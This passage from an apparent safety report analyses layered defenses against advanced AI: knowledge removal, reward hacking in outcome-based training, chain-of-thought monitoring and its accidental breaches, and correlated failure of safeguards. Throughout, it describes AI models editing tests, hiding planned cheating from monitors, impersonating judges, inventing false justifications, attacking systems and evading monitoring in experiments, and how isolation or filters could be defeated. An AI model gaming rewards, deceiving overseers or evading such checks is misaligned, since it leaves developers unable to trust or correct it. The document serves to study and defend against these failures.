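| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

RMU's effect almost disappeared in two of the three models, even though the further training contained no life science. REX's effect lasted much better, but Intern-S2 still regained almost half of what it had lost.

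The comparison favors REX in one respect, because the researchers did the further training with the removable experts attached. Removing them afterward also removed much of what the model had relearned about biology. A developer can do the same with its own model, but someone who stole the reduced model would train it without those experts, and these results do not show how quickly it would then recover the lost knowledge.

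The removed part can also restore the dangerous knowledge. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back into Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses REX, presents this as an advantage, because the developer can keep a full model for authorized users and give the public the reduced one. For superdefense, it means the developer has another dangerous file to guard, and its small size makes it faster to leak. If a trillion-parameter model had a removable part in the same proportion as Qwen3.5's extra experts, about 3%, a 1-megabit-per-second link that needs 93 days to leak the whole model could leak that part in three days. Deleting every copy would be safer, but the science would be lost permanently.

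### How much biology to remove

Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so a filter that catches nearly all of the dangerous material also removes a lot of harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of its target documents, but more than half of what it flagged at that setting was harmless. Chen and colleagues found that the main loss from filtering too aggressively was in ordinary chemistry and biology. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in their models' general knowledge, although those subjects made up only 15% of the questions.

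Aschenbrenner suggests removing "everything related to biology and chemistry", which is far more than most of these experiments attempted. Shilov and colleagues came closest with a broad filter that removed the neighboring sciences along with biology. In their small model, this raised the amount of text needed to recover the knowledge by only 8% compared with removing biology alone.

A broad filter could still suit the cluster Aschenbrenner has in mind. An automated AI researcher has little need for virology, so its developer could remove much more than the developer of a commercial chatbot could. But *Situational Awareness* also suggests setting some of the automated researchers to work on defenses against worst-case biological attacks, which they could not do without knowledge of biology. The company would need a second model for that job, and it should probably keep that model under its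 tightest isolation and monitoring.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

Jin and colleagues also removed knowledge of computer attacks, which at first seemed to work better than removing biology. Qwen3.5's score on the matching hacking test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to what guessing would score, and stayed there through the further training. Its general knowledge score fell by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for biology.

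However, the hacking test is also multiple choice and mostly measures knowledge of attacks, so a model can fail it and still be good at finding flaws in programs. The researchers' main checks for side effects covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and following instructions, but not programming. The mathematics result was a warning sign, because Gemma 4's score fell from 71% to 54% when they removed its hacking knowledge, and recovered only with further training.

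Finding a security flaw requires working out what a program does and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs. GPT-6.2 Astra used these general skills to get through the Zero Energy network, and an automated AI researcher would need them too, so removing them would leave the developer with a model of little use.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Filtering worked for biology in their own experiments, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate into harmful replies. If this hypothesis is right, hacking would be hard to filter out, because the skills behind it are in every large collection of code. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier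 looks for text about a subject, while some of the text that builds an ability may not mention the subject.

Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out information that a model could use more directly to escape or sabotage research. A developer could remove papers on how AI systems might deceive their supervisors, and on how companies set traps for these systems and monitor their reasoning. Unlike removing knowledge of biology, this might make sabotage harder, but neither group tested it. It would also be hard to combine with a plan to use the model for alignment research, because that work requires reading about deception and monitoring.

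### Whether a superhuman model could get the knowledge back

A superhuman model might recover removed knowledge by reading about it or by working it out. To test reading, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary of the right paper. Their filtered models did well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking could stop a model from using the summaries, but no defense the researchers tried worked when they combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

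Removing dangerous knowledge is supposed to limit a model that has got past the other defenses, but such a model can probably use the internet, where it can read the papers its developer kept from it. Removal would then deny it only knowledge that is not online or that takes laboratory practice to acquire. It would only delay the model in learning the rest.

Inside the cluster, the limit on the model's knowledge depends on what data the company brings in. OpenAI's "offline world" of saved web pages, for example, would have to go through the same filter as the training data. One unfiltered collection of journals could give the model the dangerous knowledge that the filter had removed.

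There appears to be no published experiment on whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. There are small signs, though, that models can learn from small amounts of relevant data, as Bostrom warned. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that contained only occasional bits of French, and people could still get it to produce basic French. Filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few it finds with a search tool.

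Aschenbrenner's forecast gives a rough idea of how long such a limit might last. He expects automated research to produce gains equivalent to 100,000 times as much computing power within about a year. If a filtered frontier model had the same 7,000-fold handicap in its missing subject, gains at a steady pace would make up for it in about nine months. By then the model would know as much about the removed subject as an unfiltered model knew at the start. The handicap grew with model size in the experiments, so the real delay might be longer. It might also be shorter, since predicting medical text is a poor measure of what a superhuman scientist could deduce.

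Some knowledge is harder to deduce than the rest. A strong chemist might work out from general principles how to make a compound that no textbook describes, but a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which mutations appeared in a particular animal experiment. It would have to run a similar experiment or find another way to the same end, and a model confined to a data center has no laboratory. Air gaps and capability limits support each other, since the air gap keeps the model away from both libraries and laboratories.

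Filtering may also make models easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject that an unfiltered model could recall, which gives a monitor more to read. A model doing AI research would stand out if it wrote pages about the biology of viruses. This advantage shrinks as models learn to reason more without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra already does to some extent.

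A developer could safely test whether a model can rederive removed knowledge by using a harmless subject. It might remove one branch of medicine from a strong model's training data, then give the model general textbooks and plenty of time, and see how much of the branch it reconstructs. Models as small as those in the published experiments probably could not do the reasoning, so the developer would have to train a frontier model without the material, which would be expensive.

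### What developers do instead

AI companies have reason to want their models to be good at science, since customers pay for it, so they have relied mainly on controlling who can use dangerous abilities and for what. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2025 statements in which three leading companies said their models were at or near a threshold for helping people make weapons. Google DeepMind expected that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic turned on its Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain such weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

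Thresholds like these determine how carefully a company guards a model, but they do not remove the dangerous knowledge from it. In 2026, OpenAI likewise left hacking skills in GPT-6 Astra, with classifiers to restrict their use.

Some companies do filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it removed harmful material, especially on hazardous biosecurity topics, from the training data of a model it released for anyone to download. This is probably the best-known model whose developer deliberately limited its knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that other developers had also mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about it. Public results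 also conflict. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's experiment as support for his own but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

In a company's safety report, "filtering" can also mean basic data cleaning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and defers filters aimed at particular harms until future training. To know whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, a reader has to find out which subject the developer removed and whether anyone tried to restore it.

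Controlling access can work reasonably well against ordinary misuse. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users the full one. O'Brien and colleagues describe a setup in which every user gets a filtered model, but only trusted users can connect it to a database of sensitive research. The model's ability to use documents then becomes an advantage, because the dangerous knowledge stays in a database that the company can switch off.

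Account controls and classifiers stop customers from getting dangerous answers, but they do little to protect against the model itself. An automated researcher inside the company can already use whatever knowledge is in its weights, and the classifiers would no longer apply to a copy that escaped. If the company sells a filtered model but runs the full one in its research cluster, it has put the capability limit on the wrong model for superdefense.

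## Restricting how the model is trained

A model that keeps its dangerous knowledge is less of a threat if it isn't inclined to use that knowledge against people. Aschenbrenner's training restrictions are meant to prevent that inclination from forming. Under them, developers would train by imitation where possible, delay outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks as long as possible, not train against monitors, and keep chains of thought readable. Developers have since abandoned the restriction on outcome-based training and only partly kept the rule about monitors.

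### How a reward can pay for cheating

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a grader, which is a program or another AI model, scores the outcome. The task, its tools and its grader together make up an environment. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Suppose a model earns a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time and attempts that edit the tests pass 95% of the time, but at first the model edits the tests in only 1% of its attempts. After each round, training makes the model imitate its own rewarded attempts. Cheats are 1% of the attempts but about 5% of the rewarded ones, so in the next round the model cheats about 5% of the time. That share grows to 19%, 52%, 84% and 96% over the next four rounds. Cheating spreads in this example without a hostile model or a careless rater, though real training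 is less crude and the model's honest skill would improve in the meantime.

A model that learns by copying engineers' programs gets no such push, provided that the engineers did not edit the tests.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Rewards in a ten-minute exercise can reinforce only what the model does in those ten minutes. If the business in Aschenbrenner's example ran for a year, training on its profits could teach the model to hoard cash, hide losses from auditors and stop anyone from closing the business. A model that has learned this behaves much like one with long-term goals of its own.

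Adding a monitor to the programming example illustrates the rule about monitors. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought and cancels the reward whenever it raises an alarm. Sometimes the model writes down its plan to cheat, and the monitor catches 90% of these open cheats. Very occasionally the model cheats without writing down a plan, and the monitor catches only 1% of these silent cheats.

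| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 90% | 28% |
| Open cheating | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Silent cheating | 0.1% | 72% |
| Attempts the monitor flags | 8.9% | 0.8% |

The developer would see 90% fewer alarms even though the model was cheating seven times as often. If the alarms had not affected the reward, the model would have ended up cheating almost every time, but 99% of it would still have been visible, so the developer would have known that the tests needed fixing.

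Rewarding results also does nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable. If a private shorthand helps the model get more answers right, training reinforces it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that chains of thought might drift from English into "model-speak", and suggests that simple measurements and constraints could delay this. His remedy is in tension with his rule about monitors, because a developer who rewards reasoning for looking honest teaches the model to make it look honest even when it isn't.

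He wants the rules fixed in advance because he expects pressure later. He imagines a developer that catches a model misbehaving in a test, adjusts its training procedure until the problem disappears, and doesn't know whether the model has improved or only learned to pass the test. It is easier to forbid that adjustment before anyone is facing a deadline.

### How outcome-based training became standard

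Aschenbrenner expected developers to use the training he wanted them to postpone, and he predicted in the same chapter that agents trained with reinforcement learning would arrive in the near future. Three months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI stated that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning".

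Much of this training uses automatic checkers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers extended reinforcement learning from human ratings to mathematics and coding, where a program can check the outcome. In August 2026, Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* called reinforcement learning the most important training paradigm of the day. OpenAI has interrupted its reinforcement learning but has not given it up. One interruption lasted two weeks that summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

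Companies had good reasons for the change. Imitation does little to help a model with problems that nobody has solved, whereas a checker can reward a correct solution that no person could have written. Checkers also partly address Aschenbrenner's own worry that human raters could not judge a million lines of unfamiliar code. A company that held back while others switched would have fallen behind on the tasks its customers cared about most.

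Reasoning models also brought a safety benefit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that developers reward a model for its outputs, so a chain of thought that nobody grades can still reveal what the model has learned to keep out of those outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor, although it used more computing power. The paper also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability much on average, but on some tasks that required little reasoning, the chains of thought grew shorter during training and monitorability fell.

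The main objection is that the environments often reward cheating. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview, and discarded three days of training. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. A broken task can be worse than one that is easy to cheat on, because if no honest attempt can succeed, the model is rewarded only when it cheats.

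Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) warns that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed that its models were misaligned enough to break into other organizations' systems.

The case for outcome-based training is weaker for early superintelligence than it was in 2025. The safety argument depended on readable reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already much harder to monitor. Restoring the restriction would also be very expensive, since a developer would have to retrain its models without the method that taught them to reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Isolation and monitoring therefore have to compensate for the missing restriction,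 which was meant to make developers less dependent on them.

### What models learn when training punishes bad thoughts

OpenAI tested the rule about monitors in 2025, using GPT-4o as a monitor. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that models put under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts", such as a plan to cheat, could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on the chains of thought of the two models the card describes, which anyone can download. The finding does not establish how much pressure it takes for models to learn to hide bad thoughts, which turned out to matter a great deal when developers broke the rule by accident.

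Models have found other ways around monitors that affect their rewards. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to detect, and others that tricked a judge by impersonating it. A monitor that works well early in training may miss cheating later on.

Rewarding models only for their answers can also produce misleading reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often invented a justification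 for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint.

The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The invented justifications are a more worrying problem for monitoring, since they give a monitor a plausible reason to ignore a bad result.

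A newer method from Hu and colleagues tries to get the benefit of training without the damage. They let the model learn from the cheats a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a small set of extra parameters, which they delete after training. Shilov and colleagues used similar removable parts for biology. Deleting the extra parameters could prevent cheating that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

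Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But the method still puts training pressure on the chain of thought, and a model could write reasoning that accurately predicts a falsified result without mentioning that the result is false.

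### How far cheating spreads

A model that edits tests is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if learning to cheat on tests also teaches it to deceive people or attack computers. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became immoral in general, recommending theft as a way to make money and naming Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Evans's team used ordinary training on examples, so the safety of imitation learning depends on the examples.

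In November 2025 Anthropic reported that cheating learned in its production coding environments could spread in a similar way. Hu and colleagues cite this study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that reward hacking can lead to research sabotage, the route to harm that the other layers protect against least well. The researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat, so the study provides little evidence about how often this would happen in normal training.

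Anthropic's remedies included preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training. Another was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating on the task is acceptable. The model then still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the wider misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model might behave well in every standard test but badly when the context resembles its original training.

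Anthropic studied the same question on a larger scale in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could hack. In simulations, the resulting "Hacker-Opus" carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not behave comparably, and neither did Anthropic's released models, according to ITmedia. The reward hacking therefore probably caused the change.

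Hacker-Opus's misbehavior seemed aimed at little besides a high score on the current task. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond that task. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that they would grade the task and put a visible grader in its environment.

The two Anthropic studies used different models and training, so they don't establish how far cheating spreads. Also, all 80 of Hacker-Opus's training environments were hackable, a much higher share than in a normal model's training.

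A model that only seeks reward would be easier to contain than one with secret long-term plans, because a developer could predict its goal. But an automated AI researcher would work mostly on scored tasks. If a score measures how safe the model's successor is, a model that tampers with that score sabotages safety research, even if its only aim is a high score.

Ordinary tests may not distinguish a reward-seeking model from an honest one, since both do well when they know someone is grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for it. They propose instilling contrasting beliefs in a model about what earns reward. If the model's behavior follows those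 beliefs, it is probably seeking reward.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites reports that GLM-5.3 considered how its actions in training might change its later behavior, and that Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a common training method strengthens some behaviors over others. A model with that knowledge could behave well during training to avoid being changed. Cam would filter details about how models are trained out of the training data, much as Chen and colleagues suggested, but admits that the case for this so far relies heavily on intuition.

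### How developers broke the rule about monitors

OpenAI set out its version of the rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines as it learns, so they are less binding than the constraints Aschenbrenner had in mind.

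They are also narrower. Aschenbrenner would not train a model against any part of the monitoring system, whereas OpenAI would still adjust its graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environments. This is a sensible way to stop cheating that a grader can detect in a model's actions, but it may also teach the model to cheat in ways the grader can't detect, the problem Hu and colleagues describe.

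Developers can put some selection pressure on a model without a grader when they choose which training to keep. OpenAI uses its monitors' findings to help decide whether to continue a training run, and Anthropic discarded three days of training because of what it saw. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against visible reward hacking may favor models that hide it. Such selection should have a far weaker effect than training on alarms, because choosing the best of ten runs conveys little more than three bits of information about the monitor, while a training run may contain millions of graded attempts.

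Both companies also accidentally let graders read chains of thought. The table gives the breaches that Redwood Research describes.

| Model | What went wrong | Share of reinforcement learning affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% |
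| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate technical error that went unnoticed for a long time | About 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some AI graders had access to the reasoning | 1.5% |

Redwood Research guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments for this mistake. It estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks. At the time, though, Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk reports, so preserving it was not a top priority.

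In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to detect when reasoning had been included in training, ran it on past training runs and found that it had made this mistake too. Redwood's researchers know the field well and had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to avoid the mistake, but they could not have discovered it themselves.

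Keeping graders away from the chain of thought doesn't protect it completely. Training a model to produce acceptable outputs can also change how it reasons, especially if the model doesn't distinguish clearly between thinking and answering. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. A new model could therefore inherit the effects of an old breach even if its own training followed the rule.

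### Why a breach may leave no trace

OpenAI investigated whether its accident had done any harm. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference in monitorability. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls major damage unlikely and says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

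The remaining concern is harms that these tests would miss. Suppose the model mentions wanting power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader gives those attempts worse scores. With 1.5% of the training affected, that would happen only 15 times in a million attempts, so the graders' average scores would barely change. The model might learn to stop mentioning its goal while reasoning normally about everything else, in which case its monitorability score would not change either. Its chains of thought would then look like those of a model that had never wanted power.

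The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. If it did, a monitor could probably still read the model's plans when the model tried to do something harmful. The bigger problem would be losing the early warning that the model was misaligned, which a developer needs when deciding whether to train a stronger one.

Frontier training runs are so large that even fifteen attempts in a million might be enough to teach a model something. In published experiments, small amounts of pressure did not noticeably change the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that most of its experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident did. But those experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to leave out a rare, incriminating remark much faster than it changes its general tone.

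### How an outsider could check

The most direct check is to read exactly what the graders received. An auditor could do this for 100 random attempts from a training run. If 8% of all attempts exposed the chain of thought, the sample would almost certainly include one of them. If 1.5% did, the chance of including one would be 78%, and at 0.01% it would be only 1%. For a 95% chance of catching exposure that rare, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000 attempts, so a program would have to do the reading.

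Redwood Research suggests another test that could be automated. The developer would take a finished attempt, change only the chain of thought, and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. This test could also reveal an indirect leak, such as a summary of the reasoning that reaches the grader under another name.

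Both checks depend on complete records. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken out of its tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, where it later found a fourth break-in. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as serious. An auditor who samples only the files a company thinks to provide could miss relevant transcripts in the same way. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter later. That storage would also need to hold what each grader received, because a transcript alone doesn't show who read it.

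Someone with access only to the finished product can check much less. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring monitorability, but some of its tests use private data. Ordinary users see only summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI has good reason to hide the rest, because a competitor could use it to train a model without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded on average 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even AISI, which received full chains of thought, could for a time process them only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

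OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its investigation and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. It would not reveal how much reinforcement learning it had done, which is commercially sensitive but would help show whether 1.5% was a little or a lot. The reviewer found the account very reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who assumes the company chose its evidence to reassure people. A regulator judging a safety case would probably have to make the less trusting assumption.

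## Estimating the chance that all layers fail together

A safety case for superdefense needs an estimate of how likely all four layers are to fail at once. Isolation fails if the model gets itself or harmful data out of the cluster. Monitoring fails if nobody notices a harmful action in time to stop it. Capability limits fail if the model recovers the knowledge its developer removed, and training restrictions fail if the model still ends up inclined to do harm.

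The simplest method is the product rule, which multiplies the layers' failure rates. For four independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, it gives the 1 in 10,000 mentioned earlier. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this estimate depends on the layers being independent. Ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10 billion. But if they always failed together, they would do so one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

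The failure rates in these examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often any of the four layers would fail against early superintelligence. Multiplying the rates makes sense only for a route to harm that all four layers cover. It does not work for sabotage, because at least one layer does not cover it.

### One cause that disables every layer

Nuclear engineers use a simple correction to the product rule called the beta-factor method. They divide each safeguard's failures into those with a separate cause and those whose cause disables all the safeguards at once. Beta is the fraction of failures in the second group. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls this the standard treatment of common-cause failure.

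Suppose beta is a tenth. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, 1% from the shared cause and 9% from causes of its own. All four layers would fail for separate reasons about once in 15,000 times. The shared cause defeats all four once in 100 times, so the chance of joint failure is about 1%, or 100 times the first estimate.

More than 99% of the joint failures in this example come from the shared cause. Halving every layer's separate failures would therefore hardly change the total, while halving the shared failures would nearly halve it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise notes that when two protective barriers each rarely fail on their own, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

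### When the model may be beyond every layer

The beta-factor method suits a common cause that either happens or doesn't, such as a flood. The most worrying common cause here is the model's own ability, which is a matter of degree. A model clever enough to fool the monitors is also more likely to find a flaw in the network and work out the biology left out of its training.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the layers can handle its new model, in which case each layer fails 2% of the time. If they can't, which has a 10% chance, each layer fails 82% of the time. Each layer's overall failure rate is still 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%.

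All four layers almost never fail together if the model is within reach, but they do 45% of the time if it is beyond reach, even if their failures are otherwise independent. The overall chance of joint failure is a tenth of that, or 4.5%, about 450 times what the product rule gives.

| How the layers' failures are related | Four layers all fail | Five layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
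| A tenth of failures share one cause | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The model may be beyond every layer | 1 in 22 | 1 in 27 |
| Each layer fails exactly when the others do | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Each layer fails 10% of the time in every row, so a developer who measured the layers one at a time could not tell which row applied. Adding layers helps little if the model may be able to defeat all of them, because the developer would then need 35 such layers to bring the chance that they all fail together down to 1 in 10,000.

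Tests on earlier models can make the estimate far less accurate. If the layers could generally contain all of those models, the developer might find that each layer failed 2% of the time and conclude that the chance of all four failing together was about 1 in 6 million. The true chance with the new model would still be 4.5%.

In this example, once one layer has failed, the chance that the model is beyond reach rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that any other layer fails rises from 10% to 68%. This suggests that a developer whose monitor has missed an attack should have much less confidence in the three remaining layers.

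A layer that works equally well against any model lowers the chance of joint failure more than its own failure rate suggests. If one of the four layers failed 10% of the time regardless of the model's ability, the chance of joint failure would fall from 4.5% to about 0.6%. A hardware cap on the speed of an outgoing link comes fairly close to this, because a more capable model cannot make the link carry more data, though it could still persuade someone to carry data out on a disk.

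### What the layers have in common

The table lists five common causes and how each could weaken the four layers.

| Common cause | Isolation | Monitoring | Capability limits | Training restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more capable than expected | It finds unknown flaws | Its sabotage is too subtle to catch | It works out the missing knowledge | It cheats in ways graders can't detect |
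| All the AI checkers come from one model family | They approve the same flawed code | They miss the same harmful actions | They miss the same dangerous documents | They reward the same cheating |
| AI systems write the security software | Flawed network controls | Flawed monitors | Flawed data filters | Flawed graders |
| The same few people run every layer | They can open a connection | They can switch off a monitor | They can bring in unfiltered data | They can waive the rules |
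| The model recognizes tests | It doesn't try to escape | It does nothing suspicious | It hides what it still knows | It acts as if aligned |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how a flaw can go undetected when similar models write, review and test a program, even if nobody intends harm. If the flaw falls in a blind spot the models share, the builder and the reviewer both fail to recognize it, and the tester doesn't test for it.

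Models may also be too lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten leading models often rated an action more favorably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and was weak or absent for the work of people and other models. Running the monitor in a separate conversation, without presenting the action as its own, should therefore remove some of the bias, but not the blind spots that come from the monitor's training.

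Unlike the other causes, test recognition makes every layer look stronger than it is, even if it weakens none of them. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the developer will underestimate every layer's failure rate. More tests of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in the wrong estimates.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai made a systematic comparison of this kind for alignment techniques, which try to make a model safe in the first place. They deliberately left out monitoring, and their results do not cover the four layers of superdefense. They compared seven techniques with seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing:

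- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely;
- judging work is not much easier than doing it;
- the model generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The two that use AI supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer who combined all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques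 would provide.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, might expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, doesn't depend on models opposing one another, but a deceptive model might trick it. Almost no condition on the list threatens both. The main exception is dangerous generalization, which threatens six of the seven techniques. The seventh is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Companies have little reason to build it, because it would probably be less capable than its competitors for some time.

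Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is uncertain in places. For example, their table marks iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, as free of both deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't give the probability of any condition, so it can't be used to calculate beta. The analysis is still useful as a model for a safety case. It suggests that safeguards that fit easily into current practice tend to share weaknesses because they rely on the same training process, and that safeguards with different weaknesses tend to be more burdensome, as an air gap is.

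### Evidence from software and language models

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the versions make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Without communicating with one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

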